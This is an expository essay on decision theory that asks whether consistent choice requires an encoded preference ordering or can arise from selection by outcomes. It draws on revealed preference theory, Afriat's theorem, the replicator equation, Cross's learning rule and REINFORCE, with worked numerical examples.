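# Whether consistent choice needs an encoded preference ordering or can come from selection by outcomes

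## What are a preference ordering, consistent choice and selection by outcomes?

Decision theory studies how choosers pick, or ought to pick, among options. Much of it rests on the idea of consistency. A chooser is consistent if a single ranking of the options could have produced all of its choices. People, animals, firms and computer programs sometimes come close to this standard, and there are two accounts of how. One is that the chooser contains a ranking, or a scale of value, and chooses according to it. The other is that a history of good and bad results has shaped the chooser's behaviour until its choices became consistent, which doesn't require a ranking inside it.

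A shopper at a fruit stall likes mangoes best, then apples, then plums. She consults this ranking and buys the highest-ranked fruit available. A small program instead uses a table with four rows, one for each selection of two or three of these fruits that the stall might offer. Each row names one fruit to buy. The entries start out random. If a row's fruit turns out badly, the row gets a new entry, and if it turns out well, the entry stays. After enough market days, the table has mango for every selection that includes a mango, and apple when the stall has only apples and plums. The shopper and the program now buy the same fruit every time, although the program contains only four separate instructions and no general ranking of fruit. We need some definitions before asking whether consistent choice in real choosers works more like the shopper's or the program's.

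### Orderings and utility functions

A preference ordering is a ranking that is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, one ranks above the other or they tie. It is transitive if, for example, mangoes ranking at least as high as apples, and apples at least as high as plums, means that mangoes rank at least as high as plums. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, picture such an ordering as a person's answers to a long questionnaire that asks, for every pair of options, whether the person prefers one, prefers the other or finds them equally desirable.

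Whether someone's preferences are complete depends on what counts as a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry gives the example of someone who has to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and who may have no view. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, she has one as soon as she has to pick something. But if it is a considered judgement, she may lack one, and her forced choice is not evidence of one. An experiment that forces a choice on every trial will therefore show completeness even in a worm, a lookup table or a coin.

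A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options. On a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. We can build one by numbering the options from the lowest-ranked up, starting at 1 and giving tied options the same number. In the fruit example, plums get 1, apples get 2 and mangoes get 3. Only the order of the numbers matters, so −4, 7 and 100 would work equally well. Osborne and Rubinstein add that describing a person by a utility function does not imply that she derives her preferences from one.

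These definitions put no limit on what a chooser ranks highly. Someone who always picks the most painful option is consistent. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, complains that economists have reduced rationality to little more than this structural test, which any ordering can pass. Choosing consistently is separate from getting good results, so a process that rewards good results does not automatically reward consistency.

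### How hard is consistency to achieve by luck?

Suppose an observer records one choice from each pair of three fruits, and the chooser never declares a tie. There are three pairs with two possible picks each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Six of these match the six ways of ranking three fruits. The other two are cycles: mango over apple, apple over plum and plum over mango, or the reverse of all three. A chooser that tosses a fair coin for each pair will therefore match a ranking three-quarters of the time.

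The test becomes much stricter if the observer also records the pick from all three fruits together. There are then 24 possible records, which economists call choice functions, and Osborne and Rubinstein count only six that a strict ranking can produce, so a random chooser passes one time in four. In twelve of the eighteen failures, the pairwise choices alone fit a strict ranking. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, describe a diner of this sort, adapted from a much older example. He takes chicken over steak, and either of them over frogs' legs, but takes steak when all three are on offer. He may have a good reason, since a kitchen that prepares frogs' legs probably also cooks a decent steak. If the observer counts steak from a better kitchen as a different option, the diner's choices are consistent, so a verdict of inconsistency depends on how the observer has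 divided up the options.

Adding options also makes the test stricter, because the number of transitive patterns grows much more slowly than the total number of possible patterns across the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that *n* options form.

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Chance that coin tosses pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
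| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |
| 9 | 36 | about 69 billion | 362,880 | about 1 in 190,000 |

The last row corresponds to a survey in which Osborne and Rubinstein asked people to compare nine holiday packages, two at a time. Of roughly 1,300 respondents, only 15% never violated transitivity. Nine packages form 84 groups of three, and someone choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in 21 of them on average. The median respondent violated transitivity in 6, though the comparison is rough because the survey allowed ties. Most respondents were far more consistent than chance but still fell short of a preference ordering, which suggests that consistency is better treated as a matter of degree.

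### Choosers that vary from trial to trial

A pass-or-fail test also suits only choosers that give the same answer each time. Many do not: the same person or animal, offered the same pair again, may pick differently. The usual way to extend the idea of an ordering to such choosers is a score model, which gives each option one number and makes the probability of each choice depend only on the difference between two numbers. In its commonest form, the logit, the probability of choosing A over B is

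$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A)-u(B))/\lambda}}$$

where *u* is the score and *λ* sets the amount of noise. Other literatures call this the Bradley-Terry model, or call the chooser "Boltzmann-rational". Give mangoes a score of 2, apples 1 and plums 0, with *λ* = 1. Mango then beats apple 73% of the time, apple beats plum 73% of the time, and mango beats plum 88% of the time. As *λ* shrinks towards zero all three figures approach 100%, and the chooser turns into the shopper at the stall. The gaps between scores carry information here, as they did not in the utility function above. Raise the mango's score to 5 and the ranking stays as it was, but mango now beats apple 98% of the time.

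A model that explains choices by giving each option a score requires more than a consistent ranking. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) distinguishes two conditions. Suppose a chooser usually picks mango over apple and apple over plum. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick mango over plum at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity, which a score model requires, says it must pick mango over plum at least as often as the higher of the other two rates. A chooser that picks mango over apple 90% of the time, apple over plum 90% of the time and mango over plum 60% of the time meets the weak condition but not the strong one. It has a definite order of favourites, but no single set of scores accounts for all three rates, possibly because some pairs are harder to compare.

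Another possible reason is that several choosers are being treated as one. In a snack-food experiment that Si reanalyses, subjects as a group chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. From the first two figures, the logit would predict about 88% for the third. But a population of perfectly consistent people could have produced these figures if 58% of them ranked KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit snacks third, and most of the rest ranked fruit snacks first.

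Pooling people's choices can also hide inconsistency. Caliari and Petri pair their diner with a second one who has the opposite habit, choosing steak over chicken, but chicken once frogs' legs are on the menu. A half-and-half mixture of the two yields exactly the same totals as a population in which half the people rank chicken first and half rank steak first, even though nobody in the mixture has a ranking. The example depends on an even split, since with a 51 to 49 split at least 2% of the diners would have to be consistent, but it shows that consistent totals don't prove that the individuals are consistent.

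### Three meanings of "encoded"

"Encoding an ordering" can mean several things. The simplest meaning is that the chooser stores a ranked list, or a number for each option, and consults it when choosing. The shopper does this if she actually goes through her ranking at the stall.

In a looser sense, a system can encode a preference ordering without storing a list, provided that some measurable variable inside it tracks how highly each option stands and altering that variable changes what the system chooses. The variable might be a firing rate in a brain or a pattern of activity in a trained network, with nothing in either that resembles a written ranking. Intervention distinguishes this case from the fruit program. If plums are moved to the top of the shopper's ranking, her choice changes in every selection that includes plums. The program has no single place that stores the standing of plums,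 so changing its entry for mangoes and plums changes its choice only in that row and leaves it with a cycle.

"Encoded" can also mean only that an observer can summarise the choices with a ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein give a method for constructing this ranking that works for both the shopper and the program. The observer offers every option and notes which one is chosen, then removes it and offers the rest, repeating until one option is left. The order of removal is a ranking that reproduces every choice, as long as an option chosen from a set is also chosen from any smaller part of that set that still contains it.

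A ranking that summarises someone's choices can disagree with the chooser's own scale. Osborne and Rubinstein consider an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough, or the last one if nobody is. Suppose a candidate needs a score of at least 0, and *a* scores −1, *b* −2, *c* 1 and *d* 3. The employer's hiring is consistent, and the ranking that summarises it is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, but she ranks the candidates' quality *d*, *c*, *a*, *b*. An observer who assumed that the first ranking was her opinion of their quality would get the order of *c* and *d* wrong, and also that of *a* and *b*.

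The dispute is about whether consistent choice needs an encoded ordering, meaning a list that the chooser reads or a variable that drives its choices. An as-if ordering is an observer's summary of the choices, and by definition every consistent chooser has one. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) entry recounts, and his proposal would largely remove the dispute. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains choice. On that view, whether a given chooser has preferences is a substantive question, and tests on choices alone (revealed preference tests) may not settle it.

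### Selection by outcomes

Selection by outcomes is the rival explanation of consistent choice. It starts with strategies, which are rules that map each situation to an action or to probabilities of actions. Machine-learning researchers call them policies. Strategies vary across individuals, or within one individual from attempt to attempt. Those with better consequences persist or spread, while the rest fade. This can happen without anything foreseeing a result or comparing options in advance.

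The psychologist B. F. Skinner (1981), in *Selection by Consequences*, argued that the same kind of causation operates in natural selection, reinforcement and culture, which people usually explain separately. In natural selection, organisms differ, some leave more descendants, and genes carry their traits forward. In reinforcement, which he called operant conditioning, a single animal behaves in various ways, and the acts that bring food or another reward become more frequent in that animal. In culture, practices survive because they help the group that follows them. Skinner had drawn the parallel between evolution and reinforcement as early as 1953, and others developed it before his 1981 article. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* credits Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) with separating the processes that generate variants from the processes that select among them.

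Markets also fit Skinner's description, though he did not list them. Firms differ in how they set prices and invest, those that lose money for long enough close, and the survivors' habits remain in the industry. Programs that learn from reward fall under reinforcement. Skinner's account allows for them, since he wrote that selection by consequences occurs only in living things or in machines made by living things.

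The settings differ in pace and in what does the selecting. Reinforcement is the only one of Skinner's three settings that an observer can watch from moment to moment. It can also work against natural selection, which produced it. Evolution made certain foods rewarding, and reward then strengthens the habit of eating foods that are bad for the animal. Different kinds of results acting on the same chooser may not favour the same choices.

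Skinner also had an argument that bears directly on inner rankings. He thought psychologists were using a mistaken metaphor when they said, as they often do, that people store information about past rewards and retrieve it later. People, he wrote, "do not consult copies of earlier contingencies to discover how to behave"; past results have changed them, and they behave accordingly. This is literally true of the fruit program. Results rewrote its rows during the learning phase, so in the decision phase it just reads a row, and no record remains of the purchases that went badly.

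However, a chooser can hold a ranking without keeping a record of past results, which limits what the argument proves. The results might have rewritten a table with one row for each set of fruits on offer, or they might have raised and lowered one number for each fruit, in which case selection by outcomes has itself produced an encoded ordering. With only mangoes, apples and plums for sale, an observer could not tell these two learners apart by their purchases. Adding pears might reveal the difference. The learner with numbers needs one new number, and its choices from all seven sets that combine pears with other fruit will then fit the same ranking as its other choices. The learner with a table needs seven new rows, and its choices may fit no ranking until each row has had its own history of good and bad purchases.

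## Does consistent choice show that the chooser holds a ranking?

Economists usually see only what people buy, and the theory of revealed preference grew out of attempts to work out how much they could learn from purchases alone. By the 1930s they had largely given up treating utility as a measurable amount of satisfaction, and Hammond credits Hicks and Allen with rebuilding demand theory in 1934 on a preference ordering alone. Samuelson wanted to do without the ordering as well. His 1938 paper aimed at "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis", as Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. He put a condition directly on purchases. If a buyer takes one bundle of goods when she could have afforded a second, she must never take the second when she could have afforded the first.

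This condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, compares two bundles at a time. With three or more goods, choices can satisfy it and still not fit any ranking. Suppose a shopper buys one kilo of a single food each day.

| Day | Price of rice | Price of beans | Price of oats | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | rice |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | beans |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | oats |

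On Monday a buyer takes rice although beans are cheaper, on Tuesday beans although oats are cheaper, and on Wednesday oats although rice is cheaper. No two days contradict each other, since on Tuesday, for example, rice would have cost more than she spent. But no ranking can put rice above beans, beans above oats and oats above rice. In 1950 Houthakker proposed a condition that rules out such cycles of any length. He showed that if a buyer's responses to prices and income satisfy it, some utility function would produce the same responses.

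### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Afriat's 1967 theorem applies to real records, which contain a limited number of purchases. Economists call a bundle "revealed preferred" to another if the buyer took it when the other cost no more, and "strictly" so if the other cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict one. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state Afriat's theorem in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. Purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they could have been made by a consumer maximising a continuous and increasing utility function, meaning one where more of any good is better.

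A buyer can violate GARP in two purchases. Rice costs 2 a kilo and beans cost 1, and she spends 4 on two kilos of rice and no beans, written (2, 0). She could have bought (0, 2) for 2. Her 4 would also have bought (0, 4), so she must rank (2, 0) at least as high as (0, 4), and therefore above (0, 2). A week later rice costs 1 and beans cost 2, and she spends 4 on (0, 2), although (2, 0) would have cost her 2. By the same reasoning, she must rank (0, 2) above (2, 0).

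The argument assumes that more is better. Without that assumption, the buyer might not care what she eats, because any purchase maximises a constant utility function, as Krishnamurthy (2025) notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*.

Afriat also showed how to build a utility function from purchases that pass. For each purchase *k*, made at prices *p*ₖ, the observer looks for a utility level *φ*ₖ for the bundle *x*ₖ and a positive number *λ*ₖ that converts money into utility, such that for every pair of purchases

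$$\phi_s \le \phi_k + \lambda_k \, p_k \cdot (x_s - x_k)$$

The last term is the extra money that bundle *s* would have cost on the day the buyer took bundle *k*. If *s* would have been cheaper, the term is negative, and *s* must get a lower utility than *k*. For the buyer above, both cost differences are 2 − 4 = −2, so *φ*₂ must be at least 2*λ*₁ below *φ*₁, and *φ*₁ must be at least 2*λ*₂ below *φ*₂, which is impossible.

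A second buyer faces the same prices and spends the same money, but takes (0, 4) in the first week and (4, 0) in the second. He couldn't afford either bundle when he bought the other, so he passes. With both utility levels set to 4 and both conversion rates set to 1, Afriat's method gives the utility function min(2*r* + *b*, *r* + 2*b*), where *r* and *b* are kilos of rice and beans. The function *r*² + *b*² fits his purchases equally well. But the first function ranks (2, 2) above (4, 0), and the second ranks it below. He has never had to choose between those bundles, so his two purchases don't show whether he likes a mixed diet. More purchases would narrow the range of functions that fit, but as Krishnamurthy points out, if any increasing utility function fits a finite record, so does a concave one, the kind that favours mixtures.

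### What a representation theorem leaves open

Afriat's result is a representation theorem. Such a theorem proves that if choices or preferences meet a certain condition, a mathematical function exists that reproduces them. It does not show whether anything inside the chooser corresponds to that function.

Suppose two machines each buy rice and beans for a kitchen with a budget of 12. Each food costs 1, 2 or 3 a kilo, so there are nine possible price lists. One machine scores every affordable bundle by multiplying the kilos of rice by the kilos of beans, and buys the bundle with the highest score. The other looks up what to buy in a table with one row for each price list, which an engineer filled in by copying the first machine's purchases. With rice at 1 and beans at 3, both buy six kilos of rice and two of beans. Their purchases always pass GARP, and Afriat's method returns the same utility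 functions for both, since it uses only prices and quantities.

New prices would expose the table, much as adding pears might expose the fruit program, but a machine can handle new prices sensibly without a ranking either. A third machine spends half its budget on rice and half on beans, whatever they cost, and never compares two bundles. It buys exactly what the other two buy at all nine price lists, and with rice at 4 and beans at 1 it buys 1.5 kilos of rice and 6 of beans, just as the scoring machine does. A shopkeeper who sees only the purchases could never distinguish it from the scoring machine, though an engineer could by opening both and looking for a score to alter.

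Economists who describe people as maximising utility usually recognise that people can choose consistently without holding a ranking. Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, explains that standard models assume only that people act as if they maximise utility, much as Milton Friedman's billiard player makes his shots as if he had worked out the geometry.

Consistent choice doesn't show that the chooser holds a ranking, even when the numbers assigned to her options seem to measure strength of desire. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if someone's preferences over lotteries meet certain conditions, she can be represented as maximising expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their chances. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least is indifferent between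 a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. This puts Bangkok three-quarters of the way up her scale, which a plain ranking couldn't do. But if the observer infers her indifference from what she picks, he would also assign Bangkok 0.75 if the picks came from a table of answers to questions about lotteries.

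### Preference as a summary of choice

Some economists regard the difference between the machines as outside economics. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) give the best-known statement of this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it: only choices count as evidence for an economic theory; two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory; and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function. On this view, a preference ordering only summarises choices.

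The argument for this is partly about division of labour. If "utility" in economics just means a summary of choices, a discovery about neurons can't contradict a claim about utility. A comment published by Econlib (2006), otherwise critical of Gul and Pesendorfer's paper, grants this point and compares rejecting such neural evidence to dismissing a study of cats that claims to disprove a theorem about prime numbers. Bernheim, who shares many of Gul and Pesendorfer's concerns, explains the reasoning through an economist who wants to know how a sales tax changes purchases. Data on purchases can in principle distinguish two mental processes that lead to different purchases, and she has no need to know which process is real if both lead to the same ones.

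Bernheim's own reservation is that economists often lack the purchase data they need, so evidence from the brain might substitute for it. Dietrich and List object that the view confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots they dig up as evidence for theories about how people lived. I find this objection persuasive against the second of the three claims. Gul and Pesendorfer may have good reason to ignore the difference between the scoring machine and the table, but their reason for ignoring it isn't evidence that it doesn't exist.

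*How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that economics can't rely on choices alone even by its own standards, because it contains claims that no choice procedure could reveal. Game theory provides a plausible example. A firm deciding whether to enter a market must consider whether the firm already there will start a price war. The entrant needs a ranking of "price war" and "no price war", but only its rival ever chooses between them. A behaviourist can answer that the entrant would choose "no price war" if offered the choice. But this answer appeals to choices people would make, not just those they do make, which makes it harder to explain why a lasting disposition of this kind is only a summary of choices.

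Two objections have dominated the philosophical debate, and both have drawn replies. One concerns belief. In an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam mistakes wasabi for avocado cream and eats a spoonful. If we conclude that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, we will mispredict Sam's next meal. So to infer preferences from choices, we need to know what the chooser believes, which is a fact about her mind. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts this but argues that it does little to undermine the theory. Beliefs enter into the description of the options, so that Sam chose "what looked like avocado cream", and the preference can still be a pattern in choices among options described this way. This seems to me a fair defence of the method, although applying it now requires some view of what the chooser can perceive.

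The other objection is that if my preference for vegetarian food is the pattern of my ordering it, the preference can't explain why I ordered the falafel, because nothing causes itself. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this assumes the wrong account of explanation. On a unificationist account, we explain things by bringing many of them under a few general patterns, as a preference ordering does for many separate choices. That may be enough for economics. But the score "rice times beans" unifies the purchases of all three kitchen machines equally well, and it causes the purchases in only one of them.

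### Preference as a state of the chooser

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose account Beck discusses, holds that a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation. This is a mental state in which a person ranks alternatives, as she understands them, in light of everything she takes to matter. Dietrich and List defend a similar conclusion by appealing to scientific practice. They argue that physicists can't see electrons directly but believe in them because their best theories of matter require them. The best theories of choice refer to preferences and beliefs, so if economics is a normal science, we should treat these as real too, unless we have some special reason to doubt those theories.

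Bernheim's remarks about "as if" models suggest the reply that a utility function in such a model may be only a convenient piece of mathematics, so one can accept the model without accepting that there is a corresponding state in the chooser's head. Dietrich and List answer with functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, whatever its physical make-up. On this view, preferences are whatever plays the role of directing an agent's actions, so they argue that a theory containing a relation with this role already contains preferences.

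I don't think this settles whether any particular chooser holds a ranking. "It maximises rice times beans" is an accurate theory of the half-and-half machine, but the machine doesn't use that product to choose. Dietrich and List advise bringing in more evidence when several explanations fit the choices, including what people say about their reasons and sometimes data from the brain. They borrow the economist Peter Wakker's distinction between paramorphic models, which match the choices, and homeomorphic models, which also match the process. The product score is a homeomorphic model of the first machine but only a paramorphic model of the other two.

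They are equally opposed to explaining everything by neurons. When a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner prepares food, we explain its behaviour better by supposing that it wants to eat and believes there is food there than by tracing its nerve impulses. We can also predict that it will go to the living room if the smell of food starts coming from there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and his best-known illustration is a chess program. A programmer remarked of a rival's program that it thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to an opponent, who could count on chasing the queen around the board, even though no line of the program's code had that content.

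Dennett's example is strong evidence that describing a program in terms of wants can be predictive and useful even when nothing inside the program represents those wants. The natural reply is that the programmer described a side effect. Suppose the program scored positions partly by how many squares its pieces could reach. A queen that leaves the back row can reach many more squares, so the program would tend to bring it out early. In an unusual position where moving a knight opened more squares, the program would leave its queen where it was, and the description that it wants to bring its queen out early would predict the wrong move. That description fits the games it was based on but may fail in others, where a description of the scoring rule would still hold.

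The program in this example does have an inner ranking, though the example is easy to misread as a case of choice without one. The program scores positions and picks the move with the best score, so it encodes an ordering of positions by score. "Queen out early" appears nowhere in that ordering. So finding that a chooser has some inner ranking doesn't show that it has the ranking an observer attributed to it.

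### How finely may we describe the options?

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen argued that we can't judge whether choices are consistent from the choices alone, because consistency depends on what the chooser is trying to do. Behaviourists and mentalists usually agree that an observer can judge this. Dietrich and List retell Sen's example of a dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, she politely takes the medium one. When only the medium and the small are left, she takes the small. Her choices fit no ranking of apples by size, but nobody who understood her manners would call her confused.

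The standard response is to count the medium apple as a different option when a larger one is there, which is how the diner with the frogs' legs was made consistent. The guest has a consistent ranking of apples described this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome turns this response into a general principle. Suppose someone compares one pair of cars by speed, another by safety and a third by beauty, and ends up with cyclic preferences. Broome would say that if the comparison changes how she perceives a car, the car's description should include that change, and if it doesn't, her judgement of the car shouldn't change.

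Without limits on how finely we describe options, this response makes the claim of consistency trivial. We can include in each option everything about the occasion of the choice, then assign a utility of 1 to whatever the chooser did and 0 to whatever it didn't do. Every chooser maximises a function built this way, and so does a stone that stays where it is. The buyer who broke GARP also passes if we count "two kilos of rice when rice costs 2" and "two kilos of rice when rice costs 1" as different goods, because she then never faces the same option twice.

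How much a claim of consistency rules out depends on how often the same option appears on different occasions. Three sizes of apple allow 24 possible records of choice, just as mangoes, apples and plums do. If we allow only strict rankings, three ways of describing an apple give very different tests of consistency.

| Description of an apple | Distinct options | Records that fit some ranking |
|---|---|---|
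| Its size | 3 | 6 of 24 |
| Its size, and whether it is the largest on the plate | 4 | 10 of 24 |
| Its size, and everything else on the plate | 9 | 24 of 24 |

Sen's guest fails on the first description and passes on the second. Nobody can fail on the third, but the second is still a real test, because someone who takes the large apple from the full plate but the medium one when offered only the large and the medium fails on both the first and the second.

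The observer must therefore decide which features distinguish one option from another before looking at the choices, and must choose features that let options recur. To say that a chooser holds a ranking, I would also require that the chooser can detect those features. The only thing the kitchen machines detect about the day is its prices, so their purchases cannot express a preference for rice on Tuesdays. Restricting the utility function can also add testable content, as the assumption that more is better does in Afriat's theorem.

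Even with sensible restrictions, finer descriptions of the options give reason to doubt that the ranking is in the chooser's head. Beck discusses a later paper in which Thoma describes someone who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her choices count as consistent only if we rank "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before a meeting" as separate options. Thoma doubts that people form such detailed attitudes before they choose, and points out that the desires of everyday psychology are much coarser. Beck replies that this misjudges what a functionalist has to claim about preferences. A functionalist could indeed use decision theory, instead of everyday talk, to define the role that a preference plays. But the coffee drinker may well have just two desires, for the taste of coffee and for calm, whose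 strengths vary with what she has to do that day. Those desires would then be real states that cause her choices, while the detailed ranking of drinks and days would exist only in an observer's description of her.

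## How does selection by outcomes produce consistent choices?

The fruit program became consistent by replacing entries that led to bad results and keeping those that led to good ones. Biologists, economists and computer scientists have each described this process more exactly. The biologists' version describes how the mix of types in a population changes, and the others describe how one learner changes its own habits, but the arithmetic is nearly the same in all of them. This arithmetic explains how choices can become transitive when no part of the chooser ranks anything. It also includes a number for how good each result was, and some researchers argue that this number is itself a scale of value.

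### The replicator equation

Imagine 200 birds that often find two kinds of seed, A and B, side by side. Half of them have inherited a habit of taking A, and half a habit of taking B. Each bird that takes A leaves three offspring, each bird that takes B leaves two, and the parents then die. The next generation has 300 birds that take A and 200 that take B, so the share that takes A has risen from 50% to 60%. A generation later it reaches 69%, although no bird has compared the seeds.

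The replicator equation describes the same process in continuous time:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that follows strategy *i*, *f*ᵢ is that strategy's payoff, and *f̄* is the average payoff across the population. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. Subtracting the average keeps the shares adding up to one, but nothing in the population performs the subtraction. With the birds, the average enters the calculation only when an observer divides 300 by 500 to get a share.

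With two strategies, the right-hand side for A becomes *x*(1 − *x*)(*f*_A − *f*_B), where *x* is the share that takes A. Change is fastest at an even split. It stops when the share reaches 0 or 1, because there is then no variation to select from.

Payoffs can also depend on what the rest of the population does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the standard example, in which two animals contest a resource worth 2. Two hawks fight, and because injury subtracts 4 from the loser's payoff, each gets −1 on average. A hawk takes the whole resource from a dove, and two doves get 1 each. If a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3*p* on average and a dove earns 1 − *p*. Hawks therefore spread when they are rare and decline when they are common, until the population settles at half hawks and half doves. Selection has a fixed order to reproduce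 when payoffs are fixed, as they are for the seeds, but not here, because neither strategy is better in general.

### Cross's learning rule

In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a rule for a single learner, which stores one probability for each action and nothing else. After it takes action *k* and receives a reward *r* between 0 and 1, it changes the probabilities as follows, with *α* setting the size of the step:

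$$p_k \leftarrow p_k + \alpha r\,(1-p_k), \qquad p_j \leftarrow p_j - \alpha r\,p_j \ \text{ for every other action } j$$

Suppose two actions give rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, the learner is equally likely to take either at first, and *α* is 0.5. If it takes the better action, the probability of that action rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If it takes the worse one, the probability of the better action falls to 0.4. A Cross learner therefore becomes more likely to repeat whichever action it just took, even the worse one. But the increase is larger for the better action, so the probability of the better action averages 0.55 across the two equally likely cases.

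With probability *p*ᵢ the learner takes action *i* and raises the probability of *i* by *αr*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). With probability *p*ⱼ it takes some other action *j* and lowers the probability of *i* by *αr*ⱼ*p*ᵢ. On average, the probability of *i* therefore changes by *αp*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) per step, where *r̄* is the average reward under the current probabilities. This is the replicator equation again, with one learner's probabilities in place of population shares.

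In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that as the learner's steps become smaller and more frequent, its path converges to the one the replicator equation gives. They concluded that evolutionary game theory has a non-biological interpretation, in which the competing types are one learner's possible actions. Conversely, according to *From Pheromones to Policies* (2025), a swarm whose members copy successful neighbours behaves collectively like one Cross learner, and the fraction of the swarm at each food patch corresponds to the learner's probability of choosing that patch.

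The theorem concerns the limit of tiny steps, and a learner that takes larger steps can get stuck on the worse action. In the example above, each time the learner takes the worse action, the probability of the better one falls by a fifth. Starting from even odds, it has about a 5% chance of never taking the better action. With steps a tenth as large, this chance drops below one in a trillion. Ianni (2011) objects more generally that a Cross learner in a game may fail to settle on the equilibrium action even when every other action gives it a lower payoff. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out that the learner's policy stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1, so it cannot recover if it becomes certain to take the wrong action. The working-paper version of Börgers and Sarin's article also gives conditions for the match with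 evolution. When these conditions fail, the learning process follows the replicator equation only in part and also tends towards "probability matching", or choosing actions in proportion to how often they succeed.

The link to evolution doesn't depend on the details of Cross's rule. In *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004) looked for rules that reliably improve a learner's choices on average. They found a large variety, all related to the replicator equation.

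Some learners that follow this equation do keep scores. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) compares Cross's rule, which keeps no separate score for each action, with a learner that adds up the reward from each action and picks actions in proportion to the totals. On average, the second learner's probabilities also follow the replicator equation, apart from a factor that changes the speed. So we can't tell from the average course of learning whether a learner keeps scores. The distinction hardly matters if the learner always faces the same set of actions, since its probabilities put those actions in an order. It matters when the set of options varies, as it does in any test of consistency.

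### REINFORCE

Programs with many adjustable parameters need a more general rule. The computer scientist Ronald Williams published one in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and it became the basis of policy-gradient methods. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* sets out the steps. The program first runs through an episode, choosing actions with its current probabilities. For each action it then computes the return *G*, which is the total reward that followed, usually with later rewards counting for less. Finally it changes its parameters *w* according to

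$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, G\, \nabla_w \ln \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

where *π* is the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *η* is the step size. The term with the triangle is a gradient. It points in the direction in which a small change of the parameters would most increase the probability of the action just taken. A large return moves the parameters a long way in that direction, a small one moves them a little, and a negative one moves them back.

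### Three options without scores

For example, a learner might choose between options A, B and C two at a time, for rewards of 3, 2 and 1 respectively. It has a separate weight *w* for each pair and stores no number for any single option. It chooses the option with the higher reward with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*w*)), so at *w* = 0 it is equally likely to choose either. The gradient of the log-probability of its choice with respect to *w* is 1 − *p* if it chose the better option and −*p* if it chose the other.

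With a step size of 1, a first trial on the pair AB has two possible results. If the learner picks A, it gets 3 and the weight rises by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If it picks B, it gets 2 and the weight falls by 2 × 0.5 = 1. The two are equally likely, so the average step is 0.25. The general formula for the average step is

$$p(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the payoffs of the two options. The replicator equation for two strategies contains the same expression, but there it gives the change in a share, and here it gives the change in a weight. If the learner always moves by the average step, its weights develop like this:

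| Pair | Payoff difference | Weight after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | Choice of the better option after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 0.25 | 0.496 | 1.91 | 87% |
| BC | 1 | 0.25 | 0.496 | 1.91 | 87% |
| AC | 2 | 0.50 | 0.970 | 2.78 | 94% |
| AC, as a score model would have it | | 0.50 | 0.992 | 3.81 | 98% |

After a single step the learner already favours A over B, B over C and A over C. The direction of each average step depends only on which option in the pair has the higher payoff. Payoffs are numbers, so if A's is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's. The three independent weights produce consistent choices because the payoffs that shaped them were already ordered. If each option did not have a single payoff, and A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the same rule would train cyclic choices just as readily.

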